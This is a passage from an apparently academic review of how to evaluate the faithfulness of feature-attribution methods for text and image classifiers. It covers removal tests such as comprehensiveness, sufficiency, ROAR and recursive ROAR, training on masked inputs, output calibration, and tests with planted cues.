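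Leave-one-out provably gets the best possible score on two published measures, though the second result is limited to two labels. The first measure is the rank correlation between a method's scores and the effects of deleting each word alone, where leave-one-out scores a perfect 1 by definition. The second is the share of predictions that change when the top-ranked word is deleted. The proof for this measure does not hold in general for more than two labels. With three labels, deleting one word might lower the predicted label from 0.90 to 0.40 and leave it ahead of two rivals at 0.30. Deleting another might lower it only to 0.45 but raise a single rival to 0.55, which changes the prediction. Leave-one-out would rank the first word higher because deleting it causes the larger drop.

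For their own experiment they chose comprehensiveness minus sufficiency. They average each measure over every possible number of words, from none to all L words in the sentence, where ERASER used five cut-offs. Both measures depend only on the order of the words, so the task is to find the best order. Their sentences average 19 words, which can be ordered in about 10¹⁷ ways. But each term in the average depends only on the words at the top of the ranking, so the program can score a ranking before it is complete. This allows a beam search:

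1. Put each word in first place in turn and compute the partial score of each choice.
2. Keep the B best choices.
3. Extend each of these with every remaining word in the next place, add the new terms to its score, and again keep the B best.
4. Repeat until every word has a place, and return the ranking with the highest score.

A last step shifts the ranks so that words counting against the prediction get negative values where possible. Zhou and Shah tested the search with B = 100 on a sentiment classifier built on RoBERTa, a close relative of BERT. The search did not optimise the measures in the last two columns of the table.

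| Method | Comprehensiveness (higher is better) | Sufficiency (lower is better) | Difference (higher is better) | Labels changed by deleting the top word (higher is better) | Share of words deleted before the label changes (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Beam search | 0.740 | 0.020 | 0.720 | 25.0% | 25.2% |
| LIME | 0.682 | 0.033 | 0.649 | 25.5% | 28.1% |
| SHAP | 0.612 | 0.034 | 0.578 | 23.0% | 36.1% |
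| Integrated gradients | 0.525 | 0.044 | 0.481 | 16.9% | 39.6% |
| Leave-one-out | 0.509 | 0.040 | 0.469 | 26.4% | 40.6% |
| Gradient | 0.327 | 0.108 | 0.218 | 10.5% | 54.5% |
| Random | 0.218 | 0.212 | 0.006 | 3.4% | 72.3% |

The search took 4.37 seconds, slightly less than LIME's 4.75. With B = 1 it took 0.38 seconds and still beat LIME, with a difference of 0.697. That speed depends on short sentences. With B = 1, the search scores L(L + 1)/2 partial rankings, which is 190 for a sentence of 19 words but about 300,000 for a text of 774 tokens, the average length in ERASER's Movie Reviews.

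Zhou and Shah found little sign that an explanation made to maximise one measure exploits its quirks and does badly on others. The search came third and first on the two measures in the last columns of the table. When they added random noise to the rankings, its results fell slightly faster than those of other methods but stayed the highest on the target measures. The scores it gave to words also matched human ratings of how positive the words are more closely than those of any other method except LIME, though this agreement is evidence of plausibility.

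The results were more mixed when Zhou and Shah planted cues in the training data so that they knew which words the model had to use. Beam search, LIME and leave-one-out all found single inserted words perfectly. When only one class had an extra sentence, 92% of the search's top-ranked words were planted ones, against 84% of LIME's. When both classes had extra sentences, the figures were 67% for the search and 72% for LIME. The search also did worse than SHAP when the cue was a choice between small words, such as "a" for one label and "the" for the other. It did best where the cue suited a test based on deletion. Zhou and Shah explain that deleting an extra sentence restores a text of the other class, while deleting "a" does not produce "the".

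They also explain why their argument does not apply to tests with planted cues. Comprehensiveness is computed from only the text and the model, which the attribution method also has, so a program can optimise it directly. A test with a planted cue uses the experimenter's knowledge of the cue, which the method does not have, just as an accuracy test uses labels hidden from the classifier.

Conversely, any attribution method d can be turned into a measure. For example, an explanation e can be scored by −‖e − d(x)‖, its negative distance from the explanation that d returns. Method d will always get the best score on this measure. A benchmark that scored every method by its distance from LIME would look circular. Zhou and Shah recommend testing whether explanations bring a practical benefit, such as helping people find spurious correlations.

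### What the circularity charge hits

Ju and colleagues agree with Zhou and Shah on the facts but respond differently. Ju and colleagues see the overlap between test and method as a reason to stop ranking methods by removal, while Zhou and Shah recommend using the method that the test implies. The right response depends on what the researcher wants to know.

Some questions are about a model's behaviour, such as whether a classifier would still have called a review negative without the word "dreadful". Deleting the word and running the model again answers this question. Leave-one-out does best on a test of single deletions because it computes the answer directly, and other methods are worth having only if they approximate it with less computation. This circularity is acceptable, just as it is acceptable to judge route planners by the length of their routes when a search can find the shortest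 one.

The charge does apply to researchers who use the same test to support a claim about the model's hidden reasoning. Ju and colleagues show why with a model based on a design by Slack and colleagues. The model detects whether a text is an original or a copy with one word missing, then sends originals to the real classifier and shortened copies to an unrelated one. Leave-one-out scores for this model therefore describe the unrelated classifier. They correctly predict what the model does with shortened texts, but they reveal nothing about how it labelled the original. A test that deletes single words would still confirm the scores, because it gives the model the same shortened texts.

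Such a model is contrived, and Ju and colleagues point out that anyone who inspects its structure would discover the hidden switch. But the problem also arises in an ordinary model if it processes a sentence with missing words differently from an intact one.

Removal can still provide evidence about what a model relies on. Ju and colleagues use it themselves in the RACE experiment, where they blank out the questions, find that most answers stay the same, and infer that the model did not need the questions for those answers. That inference is reasonable because it concerns one large, clearly described change and does not require ranking attribution methods.

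Even a question about behaviour is incomplete until it specifies the removal rule. Leave-one-out measures the effect of deleting a word, while Marg measures the effect of replacing it with other likely words. Both are sensible things to measure. On this reading, their results on SST-2 do not contradict each other, since each method wins the test that uses its own removal rule. Reporting only one of the two results as "faithfulness" hides the choice of rule.

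### Whether sets of words escape the reduction

A defender of comprehensiveness can reply that researchers rarely delete just one word, and that leave-one-out can lose when a test deletes several. It lost on the review with "great" and "superb", and it scored well below LIME and SHAP in comprehensiveness on Zhou and Shah's sentences.

But the beam search shows that a test based on sets has an optimal method of its own. Removing sets also leaves the choice of removal rule open, and a linear model shows how much that choice matters. For such a model,

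f(x) = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + b

so each feature contributes independently, and the effect of removing a set is the sum of the effects of removing its members. Setting feature i to zero changes the output by wᵢxᵢ. Adding random noise to it changes the output by wᵢ times the noise, regardless of the value of xᵢ. With weights of 3 and 1 and inputs of 1 and 5, zeroing the features lowers the output by 3 and 5, so the second matters more. The same amount of noise has three times as much effect on the first.

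In *Back to the Baseline*, Picard, Boissin and colleagues (2025) prove that for linear models, replacing features with zeros makes gradient times input, integrated gradients and occlusion optimal on the deletion test, while adding uniform noise makes plain gradients optimal. A linear model is fully understood and applies the same formula to every input, including damaged ones. Two removal rules can therefore favour different methods even without uncertainty about how the model works or problems caused by damaged inputs. Picard and colleagues also tested more than 15 attribution methods on an image classifier, and the ranking by deletion again depended heavily on what replaced the pixels.

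Language models give similar results. Basu and Chakraborty (2026), in *ICE*, kept the 20% of tokens that a method scored highest and either deleted the rest or replaced them with tokens from other texts. They compared each selection with 50 random ones of the same size and recorded its win rate, the share of random selections it beat. On e-SNLI, with the 3-billion-parameter Llama 3.2, the win rates were as follows.

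| Method | Other tokens deleted | Other tokens replaced |
|---|---|---|
| Attention | 86.4% | 42.6% |
| Gradient | 83.7% | 83.4% |

In the most extreme case, attention was slightly better than gradients under deletion but worse than random selection under replacement. Across seven models and four datasets, changing the removal rule moved attention across the 55% threshold for positive evidence in 5 of 28 comparisons. For Qwen on e-SNLI, the win rates under the two rules were almost identical, at 77.3% and 77.5%. The direction of the effect also varied, and on long film reviews replacement usually gave higher win rates than deletion.

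The comparison with random selections shows that deleting almost any words can damage the output, which is another weakness of raw removal scores. When words were deleted, 18 of the 56 combinations of model, dataset and method did worse than random selection, and 14 of those 18 used gradients.

Basu and Chakraborty recommend reporting at least two removal rules and treating agreement between them as stronger evidence. This is sound advice for claims about behaviour, because a result that holds under both rules is less likely to come from the filler. But two rules can agree on a result that misrepresents the model's internal process. Basu and Chakraborty acknowledge that their tests measure what they call behavioural faithfulness, and that mechanistic faithfulness would require looking inside the model. Their test of whether agreement is informative is also weak. It includes four cases that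 they count as known failures because gradients highlighted "a" instead of a word like "gorgeous", but only human intuition rules out that the model relied on "a".

### Removal tests in recent method papers

New attribution methods still rely on removal for much of their evidence, and the removal rules differ from paper to paper. *Explaining the Reasoning of Large Language Models Using Attribution Graphs* (Walker and Ewetz, 2025) presents CAGE, a method for models that write out several steps before an answer. Many earlier methods count only each prompt sentence's direct influence on the answer. CAGE also credits a prompt sentence that influenced an intermediate step on which the answer depends. To test CAGE, Walker and Ewetz replace prompt sentences with end-of-sequence tokens, which normally mark where a text stops, and track the probability of the original output.

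CAGE builds on an existing attribution method, and the paper tries five. Two of these compute their scores by making the same replacement as the test, and integrated gradients uses the embedding of the end-of-sequence token as its baseline. This overlap matters less for the paper's main claim, which rests on comparing each method with and without CAGE. CAGE improved the removal score in all 80 such comparisons in the main results. It also did better in 17 of 20 comparisons on a test without removal, which added irrelevant sentences to maths problems so that it was known which sentences mattered.

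The overlap is more troubling for anyone who wants to know which of the five methods to use. On the maths problems with the 3-billion-parameter Llama 3, the removal test favoured sentence replacement over integrated gradients, with scores of 0.213 and 0.229 where lower is better. The test based on known relevant sentences reversed the order, with 0.420 for sentence replacement and 0.635 for integrated gradients, where higher is better. (All four figures include CAGE.)

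Jantsch, Koh and colleagues (2026), in *Layer-wise Target Propagation*, replace removed tokens with zero vectors instead. Their method passes the direction that favours the output token backwards through the network, then multiplies the result by each input token's embedding. A zero embedding would get a score of zero, so the method matches the test's removal rule. This match does not guarantee a good result, because gradient times input also multiplies by the embedding, yet its combined score on a set of factual sentences was 8.69, hardly better than 8.56 for random scores. The new method scored 28.09 on the same sentences.

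Jantsch and colleagues say that they kept zero vectors to make their results comparable with earlier work, and admit that these vectors may produce out-of-distribution inputs. They checked their scores for 1,024 attention heads against activation patching. The two top-20 lists overlapped by 70%, and the correlation between the scores was 0.80. This supports their scores for attention heads, but it does not test whether zero vectors are a suitable way to remove words.

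A method can also rank differently on removal tests than on measures designed alongside it. *Faithfulness Evaluation for Decoder-only LLM Attributions with Controlled Retained Information* (2026) introduces a method that came second or third on deletion and did slightly worse on insertion, but did better on the paper's own measures.

The method most similar to Marg comes from *Probabilistic Attribution For Large Language Models* (Shilpika, Graziani and colleagues, 2026). It compares the probability of a response given the full prompt with its average probability when any token in the vocabulary could fill one position, weighted by how well each token fits the context. Marg takes these weights from BERT, while this method takes them from the language model being studied. Shilpika and colleagues say that they make no claim about the model's decision process, so the circularity objection is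 weaker against their method. They also warn that deletion scores depend on the removal rule and that comparisons should use the same rule. Their own deletion test replaces tokens, and Marg had beaten leave-one-out under that kind of rule. On seven prompts and six models, their method usually beat or came close to the five alternatives. Ju and colleagues' results are a reason to repeat the comparison with deleted tokens before treating this as a general advantage.

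## Training or retraining models on text with missing words

Text with erased words is usually an out-of-distribution input, whatever replaces those words. Classifiers learn from whole sentences, so their training doesn't determine how they should treat a sentence with half its words blanked out. The output may change because the erased words mattered, or only because the text is unusual.

Feng and colleagues showed in 2018 that models can behave oddly on such text. Their input reduction procedure repeatedly deletes the least important word and stops just before the prediction would change. In one example, it reduced "What did Tesla spend Astor's money on?", a question from the SQuAD collection of questions about Wikipedia passages, to the single word "did". The model gave the same answer, and its confidence rose from 0.78 to 0.91. Under ERASER's formula, "did" has a sufficiency of 0.78 −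 0.91 = −0.13, which is better than the whole question's score of 0.

Feng and colleagues thought input reduction left short texts with little meaning because their models were overconfident on unfamiliar inputs, so they fine-tuned the models to be uncertain about reduced texts. Input reduction then left longer and more meaningful texts, and accuracy on ordinary texts did not fall. Later researchers have also trained models on damaged inputs, mainly to make removal tests easier to interpret.

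### Remove and retrain

Hooker, Erhan and colleagues (2018), in *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks*, let a model get used to the damage before they measured its accuracy. Their procedure for images is called ROAR, short for "remove and retrain":

1. Train a model, and use the attribution method to score every feature of every training and test example.
2. In each example, replace the top-scoring features, say the top 10%, with an uninformative value. For images, this is the average colour.
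3. Train a new model from scratch on the altered training examples and measure its accuracy on the altered test examples. Repeat this five times and average the results.
4. Do the same for larger shares of the features, and for features in random order.

A method passes if removing its top-ranked features lowers accuracy more than removing random ones. Since the new models were trained on inputs containing the filler, a fall in accuracy should reflect missing information.

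Hooker and colleagues used ResNet-50, a standard image classifier, on three collections of pictures. When they replaced a random 90% of the pixels in ImageNet pictures, the original classifier's accuracy fell from 76.68% to 0.5%. Classifiers retrained on such pictures reached 63.53%, so more than four-fifths of the drop occurred because the original classifier had not been trained on damaged pictures. The table gives accuracy after replacing 90% of the pixels and retraining. Lower accuracy is better for an attribution method.

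| Order of removal | ImageNet | Food 101 | Birdsnap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing removed | 76.68% | 84.54% | 66.65% |
| Random | 63.53% | 68.37% | 38.12% |
| Edge detector that ignores the model | 65.94% | 69.58% | 44.33% |
| Gradient | 66.75% | 78.36% | 56.08% |
| Integrated gradients | 68.20% | 80.87% | 60.30% |
| SmoothGrad-Squared | 11.09% | 8.34% | 12.40% |
| VarGrad | 10.41% | 15.69% | 9.23% |

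Gradients and integrated gradients did worse than random removal. SmoothGrad-Squared averages the squares of the gradients for 15 noisy copies of the picture, and VarGrad takes the variance of these gradients.

The poor result for integrated gradients in the removal test depends partly on how the pixels were ranked. The test used signed scores, so pixels with strongly negative scores counted as the least important. Squaring the scores, which discards the sign, put gradients and integrated gradients slightly ahead of random removal. Integrated gradients also beat random selection in the opposite test, in which Hooker and colleagues kept the top 10% of pixels and replaced the rest. On ImageNet, retrained classifiers reached 70.38% accuracy with the pixels that integrated gradients selected and 63.60% with random ones. Hooker and colleagues preferred the removal test because it separates the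 methods more clearly.

SmoothGrad-Squared and VarGrad may also have scored higher partly because they tended to remove whole objects. The other methods removed scattered pixels, which a retrained network can perhaps infer from neighbouring pixels. *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain* (2023) reports that the benchmark is persistently biased towards blurry attributions.

### Why redundant words call for recursion

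Retraining creates a difficulty when several features carry the same information. Madsen, Meade and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating the Faithfulness of Importance Measures in NLP*, give the example "The movie is great. I really liked it." If a classifier relies only on "great", a faithful attribution would highlight only that word. But when ROAR masks "great" and trains a new classifier, it can learn to use "liked" instead. Accuracy then stays high, and the faithful attribution looks no better than a random one. Hooker and colleagues had acknowledged that their test cannot distinguish an unfaithful attribution from redundant data.

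Recursive ROAR scores the remaining words again after each round of retraining. Once "great" is masked, a faithful method should give "liked" a high score, and the next round masks it too. Words that are already masked stay masked. Madsen and colleagues masked 10% of the words per round and trained every model with five random seeds. They replaced words with a mask token instead of deleting them to keep the text the same length.

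They tested four attribution methods on two models, RoBERTa and the BiLSTM with attention from Jain and Wallace's experiments. The eight datasets also came from those experiments. Three of them, from the bAbI collection, consist of artificial stories with questions that require information from one, two or three sentences of the story.

To summarise the results, they plotted performance against the share of words masked, once for the attribution method and once for random masking. Their score, RACU, is the area between the two curves divided by the largest possible area, which would occur if performance immediately dropped to the level it reaches when every word is masked. A score of 0% means the method does no better than random masking, and a negative score means it does worse. The table gives RACU in per cent.

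| Dataset | Attention, LSTM | Gradient, LSTM | Gradient × input, LSTM | Integrated gradients, LSTM | Gradient, RoBERTa | Gradient × input, RoBERTa | Integrated gradients, RoBERTa |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anaemia | 7.6 | 1.0 | 0.8 | 4.9 | 18.2 | 8.8 | 12.5 |
| Diabetes | 66.5 | 57.4 | 33.7 | 11.4 | 57.9 | 53.4 | 26.1 |
| IMDB | 29.8 | 3.1 | 28.4 | 32.5 | 25.4 | 16.9 | 35.1 |
| SNLI | 36.5 | 18.7 | −10.7 | −13.9 | 50.7 | 41.0 | 56.7 |
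| SST | 15.7 | 7.6 | 28.0 | 37.8 | 26.1 | 18.6 | 32.9 |
| bAbI-1 | 66.5 | 66.1 | 71.2 | 59.1 | 64.2 | 52.1 | 48.2 |
| bAbI-2 | 75.4 | 66.3 | 66.7 | 34.6 | 57.8 | 48.1 | 42.0 |
| bAbI-3 | 77.7 | 73.0 | 53.9 | 25.9 | 34.0 | 22.4 | −27.9 |

No method was best on every dataset and with every model. On SNLI, integrated gradients came last with the LSTM and first with RoBERTa. They take about 50 times as much computation as plain gradients, but did worse than plain gradients on bAbI-2 and bAbI-3 with both models. Attention came first or second on every dataset except SST, much better than its low correlations with gradients and leave-one-out scores would suggest. Some of the differences are uncertain. For example, the 95% interval for gradient times input on anaemia with RoBERTa extends about 23 points on either side of the score.

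Recursion made the most difference on the long diabetes summaries, which repeat much of their information. Recursive ROAR showed that gradients were faithful there, which ordinary ROAR could not do. But a round that masks 10% of the words still removes many redundant words at once. With RoBERTa on diabetes, masking the top 10% of tokens by integrated gradients, about 51 tokens, reduced performance to 65%. Masking only ten tokens, one per round, reduced it to 55%. Madsen and colleagues reached the same overall conclusions with both step sizes, although the scores depended on step size.

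Masking can also leak the correct answer. The attributions explain the true label, so a method may mark "bad" as important in negative reviews but not in positive ones. Masking the important words then leaves "bad" only in positive reviews, and a retrained model can learn this pattern. On bAbI-3, RoBERTa's performance rose slightly when 60% of the words were masked. Madsen and colleagues argue that leakage can only make a method look less faithful than it is.

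### The retrained model is a different model

ROAR scores an attribution method by the accuracy of retrained models, which the method was never used to explain. Hooker and colleagues concede this, but argue that if removing some features makes a retrained model less accurate, those features were very likely informative to the original model too.

Their own artificial data shows how the reverse inference can fail. Each example has 16 features,

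x = a z/10 + d η + ε/10

and the label depends on whether z is positive. The vectors a and d are fixed, and z, η and ε are random. Only the first four entries of a are non-zero, so only four features contain any trace of z, while all 16 contain the noise η. Hooker and colleagues fitted a linear model by least squares and then removed the 12 uninformative features first. Accuracy dropped quickly without retraining. With retraining, it did not drop until all 12 were gone. They count this as a success, because the test gave no credit to a ranking that put useless features on top.

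However, the original model uses those 12 features. They record the noise, so least squares generally gives them non-zero weights and subtracts the noise from the features that contain z. If they are removed, the original model can no longer subtract the noise correctly, but a retrained model can learn to cancel it using only the four informative features. ROAR therefore correctly shows that the label can be predicted without the 12 features, but not that the original model relied on them.

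Madsen and colleagues accept that recursive ROAR can evaluate a kind of model on a task, but not a particular trained model. The recursion adds to this problem, because the ranking comes from the original model only in the first round and from retrained models in later rounds. The procedure also requires scoring whole datasets and training a model for every method, masking level and random seed, which is impractical for large language models.

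### Training once on incomplete texts

An alternative is to train a single model on both complete and incomplete texts, then use it for the task, the attributions and the test. Hase, Xie and Bansal (2021) propose this in *The Out-of-Distribution Problem in Explainability and Search Methods for Feature Importance Explanations*, but they reject the usual reason for it, which is that the cause of a fall in confidence is otherwise unclear. They argue that the cause is clear for any fixed model, because the experimenter replaced some words and changed nothing else. Asking what the model would have done if such texts had been familiar is, in their view, asking about a different model.

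Their own objection is that people expect attribution scores to reflect what a model learned from data, and scores from removing words may not. Suppose a classifier learns the sentiment of single words from a dictionary. To score "good", an experimenter replaces it with a mask token. The classifier never saw a mask token alone in training, so its output depends on accidents such as the random starting values. If "good" gets 0.95 and the mask happens to get 0.90, leave-one-out gives "good" a score of 0.05. With another random seed, the mask might get 0.30 and the score would be 0.65, even if both classifiers treat "good" identically.

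Hase and colleagues compared five removal rules by removing 20%, 50% or 80% of the words at random and measuring how far accuracy fell. They took a smaller fall as a sign that the altered text was less strange to the model. Mask tokens and a rule that stops the network from attending to the removed words both did well. Zero vectors were up to 10.45 points worse than mask tokens. Averaging over words sampled from a language model, the rule behind Marg, was often more than ten points worse than the best rule, although it produces the most natural sentences. Accuracy may be a poor measure of strangeness here, because sampled words can add misleading evidence even when the resulting sentence is ordinary.

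Their fix, Counterfactual Training, adds a second copy of every training text with the same label but only 5%, 10%, 20% or 50% of its words, chosen at random. This lowered accuracy on complete texts by an average of 0.7 points across six datasets. Accuracy on incomplete texts rose by up to 22.9 points, and the differences between removal rules almost disappeared. The comparison used separate models for each rule, trained with that rule. The result suggests that models can be trained to handle almost any filler, but it does not show that one model would give the same attributions under every rule.

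The training also changed the scores of attribution methods. The table compares BERT models on SNLI after standard training and after Counterfactual Training, with scores in percentage points.

| Method | Sufficiency, standard (lower is better) | Sufficiency, counterfactual | Comprehensiveness, standard (higher is better) | Comprehensiveness, counterfactual |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Parallel Local Search | −1.65 | 14.16 | 87.95 | 86.18 |
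| Random search | −1.54 | 15.38 | 87.36 | 84.63 |
| LIME | 20.00 | 27.08 | 82.18 | 75.34 |
| Anchors | 11.93 | 30.96 | 55.72 | 48.86 |
| Gradient search | 17.55 | 33.98 | 53.15 | 49.36 |
| Integrated gradients | 43.76 | 32.91 | 34.01 | 43.22 |

LIME ranked below Anchors and gradient search on sufficiency with the standard models, but above both after the new training. The ranking on comprehensiveness barely changed.

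Parallel Local Search is Hase and colleagues' method, and like Zhou and Shah's beam search, it optimises the measure directly. It starts from ten random sets of words and, for each, repeatedly tries a similar set and moves to it if the score improves. Random search draws sets at random and keeps the best. With a typical limit of 1,000 model runs per explanation, random search beat LIME on sufficiency in nine of ten comparisons, and Parallel Local Search was the only method that consistently beat random search.

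The searches' sufficiency scores on the standard models were negative, meaning that a few words made the model more confident than the whole text did. Feng and colleagues found the same pattern. Hase and colleagues conclude that strange inputs make these measures easy to exploit, since a search can readily find fragments that push confidence towards 0 or 1. This explains the sufficiency scores well, but the drop in comprehensiveness, from 72.78 to 47.80 points for the local search on BoolQ, has a second possible cause. A model trained on fragments has learned to use whatever words remain, so removing the important ones may really affect its output less. In that case, the training has changed how the model works as well as how accurately the test describes it.

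### Masked fine-tuning and a check for strange inputs

*Faithfulness Measurable Masked Language Models* (Madsen, Reddy and Chandar, 2023) replaces the retraining in Andreas Madsen's earlier recursive study with a single round of fine-tuning. It starts from RoBERTa, which has already learned to fill in masked words. Such models are usually trained on texts with only 12% or 15% of the words masked, whereas a removal test can mask anything from none of the words to all of them. They are also likely to forget the mask token during ordinary fine-tuning.

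Masked fine-tuning leaves half of each training batch intact to preserve performance on ordinary text. For each text in the other half, it picks a random masking rate between 0% and 100% and masks that share of the words at random. Madsen and colleagues argue that language models have enough spare capacity to learn to handle both intact and masked text. Because the masked words are chosen at random, their positions carry no information about the label, so the model cannot learn to predict the label from them, as it can in ROAR.

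At test time, however, an attribution method chooses which words to mask, so the masks are not random. Madsen and colleagues therefore check whether the masked texts are still in-distribution for the model. They run the model on randomly masked validation texts and record the distribution of its internal values. They then calculate how unusual the internal values for each masked test text are relative to that distribution, and combine the results into one p-value for the whole test set. A low p-value suggests that the texts are out-of-distribution, but a high one does not prove that they are in-distribution, because the test can fail to detect a difference.

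The faithfulness test then works like recursive ROAR but without retraining, so the model being tested is the same one that makes the predictions. The test masks the top-ranked words, recomputes the attributions on the masked text, masks more words, and compares the model's performance with its performance under random masking.

Madsen and colleagues tested masked fine-tuning on 16 classification datasets with nine attribution methods. Methods that mask words, such as leave-one-out and beam search, were generally more faithful than gradient methods, and masked fine-tuning consistently made them more faithful. Some gradient methods improved too. Masking methods have an advantage because they use the same operation as the test, so their lead over gradient methods is weaker evidence than their improvement after fine-tuning.

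Training on random masks also gives the mask a definite meaning, because the best possible model under this training returns the probability of the label given the visible words. For an ideal classifier, this probability is the conditional value function that Sarpong and Commey describe, so a predictable word such as "Angeles" after "Los" gets a low score even if the model uses it whenever it is present.

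### Adapting a model that already exists

Bhalla, Srinivas and Lakkaraju (2023), in *Discriminative Feature Attributions*, adapt a finished classifier so that it tolerates the removal of unimportant features only. They have tested their method, DiET (Distractor Erasure Tuning), on images but not on text. It makes a copy f of the original model f₀ and alternates between two steps. The first looks for a small mask m that leaves the copy's output almost unchanged, by minimising

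size of m + λ₁ × |f(x) − f(x with only the pixels in m)|

The second adjusts the copy by minimising

|f(x) − f(x with only the pixels in m)| + λ₂ × |f₀(x) − f(x)|

The last term keeps the copy's outputs close to the original's. On three image datasets, the copies agreed with the original models' predictions for 99.5% to 100% of intact images and 97.5% to 100% of images reduced to the selected pixels.

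Bhalla and colleagues also tested the masks on images where they knew which pixels mattered to the classifier. In one dataset, they added a faint patch of noise to every chest X-ray labelled normal, and confirmed that the classifier relied on it. The overlap between the pixels DiET selected and the patch was 0.821, where 1 is perfect, compared with 0.528 for the best of four gradient-based methods.

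The copy may use different pixels from the original even though their predictions agree closely, since two models can reach the same outputs in different ways. Bhalla and colleagues' theory has a similar gap. They define the true attribution as the smallest part of an image that contains all the information about its label, and prove that their approach recovers it if the classifier is ideal and that information is not redundant. But a real classifier may ignore some of the information, and text is highly redundant.

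Sridhar, Xue and Wong (2026), in *Missingness Bias Calibration in Feature Attribution Explanations*, leave the original network unchanged and correct only its outputs. They study missingness bias, the systematic shift in predictions when features are missing. In their example, a classifier detects a tumour in a brain scan but predicts "healthy" after they black out irrelevant areas, although the tumour is still visible. They measure the bias by comparing how often the model predicts each class for inputs with missing features and for intact inputs.

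Their method, MCal, passes the model's raw class scores z through one linear layer,

corrected scores = W z + b

They fit W and b so that the corrected prediction for a damaged input matches the model's own prediction for the intact one. The best correction depends on how much is missing, so they recommend fitting a separate W and b for each removal rate. They tested MCal on eight medical datasets, including two sets of exam questions answered by the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1. MCal often reduced the bias more than fine-tuning on damaged inputs, and accuracy on intact inputs stayed about the same. On the brain scans, it also improved the sufficiency of LIME's and SHAP's explanations.

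Sridhar and colleagues conclude that missingness bias is often superficial. Their correction works on the final class scores, so it can undo a general bias towards one class but cannot distinguish two altered texts that the network scored identically. If the correction for a two-class model is a simple shift, it also does not change how leave-one-out ranks the words, because every altered text lacks one word and gets the same correction. LIME and Shapley values could change more, since they compare texts with different numbers of missing words.

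### Interventions that a language model was trained to handle

*Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (Madsen, Ismail and colleagues, 2026) presents Steerling-8B, a text-generating diffusion model with eight billion parameters from the company Guide Labs. The model is trained from the start to restore randomly masked tokens, at masking rates from 0% to 100%, so masked text resembles its training data. An input token's attribution score is the drop in the output token's raw score when a mask replaces the input token. This is leave-one-out with a baseline that the model saw in training.

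The team turns the familiarity of the altered text into part of the definition of faithfulness. An attribution is faithful for a given model and a given set of interventions if it meets two conditions. Agreement requires the attribution to predict the effect of each intervention to within a tolerance ξ:

| observed change − predicted change | ≤ ξ

Validity requires the model to have been trained on the same kind of intervention. Replacing words with zero vectors therefore fails on validity for an ordinary classifier, which was not trained on such inputs. A gradient can fail on agreement, because it describes the effect of a tiny change, while people usually want to know the effect of removing a word.

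Under this definition, faithfulness depends on the choice of interventions. In the review with "great" and "superb", the leave-one-out scores exactly match the effect of masking either word alone, but their sum is far smaller than the effect of masking both. The scores are therefore faithful for single masks but not for pairs, unless the tolerance is very large. Training the model on masked text would not remove this difference, because the example already assumes that the classifier handles missing words perfectly.

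Steerling-8B scores within about 10% of the average benchmark performance of open models of similar size, which were trained with roughly two to 16 times as much computation. The comparison does not isolate the effect of masking on performance, because Steerling-8B also contains a module that routes its outputs through labelled concepts.

### The case for measurable models

Madsen, Lakkaraju and colleagues (2024) make the general case for designing models so that explanations can be tested in *Interpretability Needs a New Paradigm*. They see failures in both established approaches. Researchers who build interpretability into a network's architecture usually constrain only part of it, such as the attention layer, and leave the rest opaque. Researchers who explain finished models can't control how the models respond to their methods, and the field has alternated between proposing methods and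 debunking them.

A faithfulness measurable model keeps a general-purpose architecture and changes only the training, so that a removal test is valid for that model. Because the test then takes little compute, a program can search for the explanation with the highest score. Madsen and colleagues count the work of Hase and colleagues and a GPT-2 version by Vafa and colleagues as early examples. They list the beliefs on which the approach depends, including that the search is computationally feasible and that such training need not reduce accuracy. Counterfactual Training did reduce accuracy slightly, by 0.7 points. Madsen and colleagues also warn that people find it hard to spot the flaws in a new kind of argument for faithfulness.

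One such flaw may be the assumption that a model processes familiar inputs normally. Madsen, Reddy and Chandar compare masked fine-tuning to learning two tasks, one on masked texts and one on intact texts. A network could learn partly separate ways of doing these tasks, and its behaviour on masked text would then be a poor guide to how it processes intact text. Their statistical check would not detect this, because it compares masked test texts with masked validation texts and so shows only that the masks are familiar.

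Madsen and colleagues acknowledge that importance scores have several definitions of truth, and they adopt the one based on erasure. Their training makes the effect of masking a well-defined property of the model, so someone who wants to know how the model would respond without certain words can rely on this effect. But the training gives no reason to prefer that question to one about substituting other words.

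The argument about established approaches also applies in practice to the proposed one. Madsen and colleagues observe that companies rarely use specially designed interpretable models, because they lack the expertise to build them and prefer ready-made models. Masked fine-tuning is much easier than designing a new architecture, but someone still has to do it before deploying the model. If a bank has already deployed an ordinary classifier, attributions from a fine-tuned copy describe the copy rather than the deployed classifier. MCal leaves the network unchanged, but it needs the raw class scores, which some commercial language models do not provide. Customers who receive only text cannot apply any of these repairs.

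## Planting a shortcut so that the right answer is known

An experimenter can also avoid removing words by controlling the data so that only certain words reveal the correct label. A model that predicts the label accurately must then be using those words, so an attribution method should rank them first. Lyu and colleagues recommend such tests, which they call white-box evaluation.

### Documents assembled from mixed sentences

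Poerner, Roth and Schütze (2018) presented an early version for text in *Evaluating neural network explanation methods using hybrid documents and morphosyntactic agreement*. They shuffled sentences from newsgroup posts, joined them ten at a time into hybrid documents, and had a trained classifier label each document. If the classifier chooses "electronics", the word that the attribution method scores highest should come from an electronics post. A method's accuracy is the share of documents in which this happens. They also made hybrids from Yelp reviews.

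This test needs no human highlights, which Poerner and colleagues consider a poor guide to what a classifier uses. For example, the surname "Kolstad" occurs 13 times in the newsgroup collection, 11 of them in electronics posts, so a classifier probably learns it as a sign of that topic, but a human annotator did not mark it as relevant. Poerner and colleagues also prefer hybrid documents to word deletion because every sentence stays grammatical, even though the document as a whole makes no sense.

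On the newsgroup hybrids with an LSTM, the gradient norm (the root of the summed squares) was right 25% of the time, hardly better than the 22% for random words. Gradient times input reached 59%, layer-wise relevance propagation 79%, and LIMSSE 83%. LIMSSE, a variant of LIME introduced in the same paper, runs the model on short stretches of the text. On a convolutional network, which detects short phrases, the gradient norm reached 79%.

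In a second test, a network predicted whether the next verb would be singular or plural, and an attribution method was correct if it ranked the verb's subject highest. With an LSTM, relevance propagation did this in 86% of correctly predicted cases and LIMSSE in 67%. Always choosing the word just before the verb scored 66%. LIMSSE works on at most six words at a time, so it cannot detect longer dependencies.

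The right answer is only partly known in both tests. A positive review may contain a negative sentence, and in "few if any events in history", the word "few" also signals a plural verb. Poerner and colleagues concede that the absolute accuracies are unreliable but argue that comparisons between methods remain valid. Their argument holds only if the errors do not favour some methods over others.

### Three kinds of planted cue

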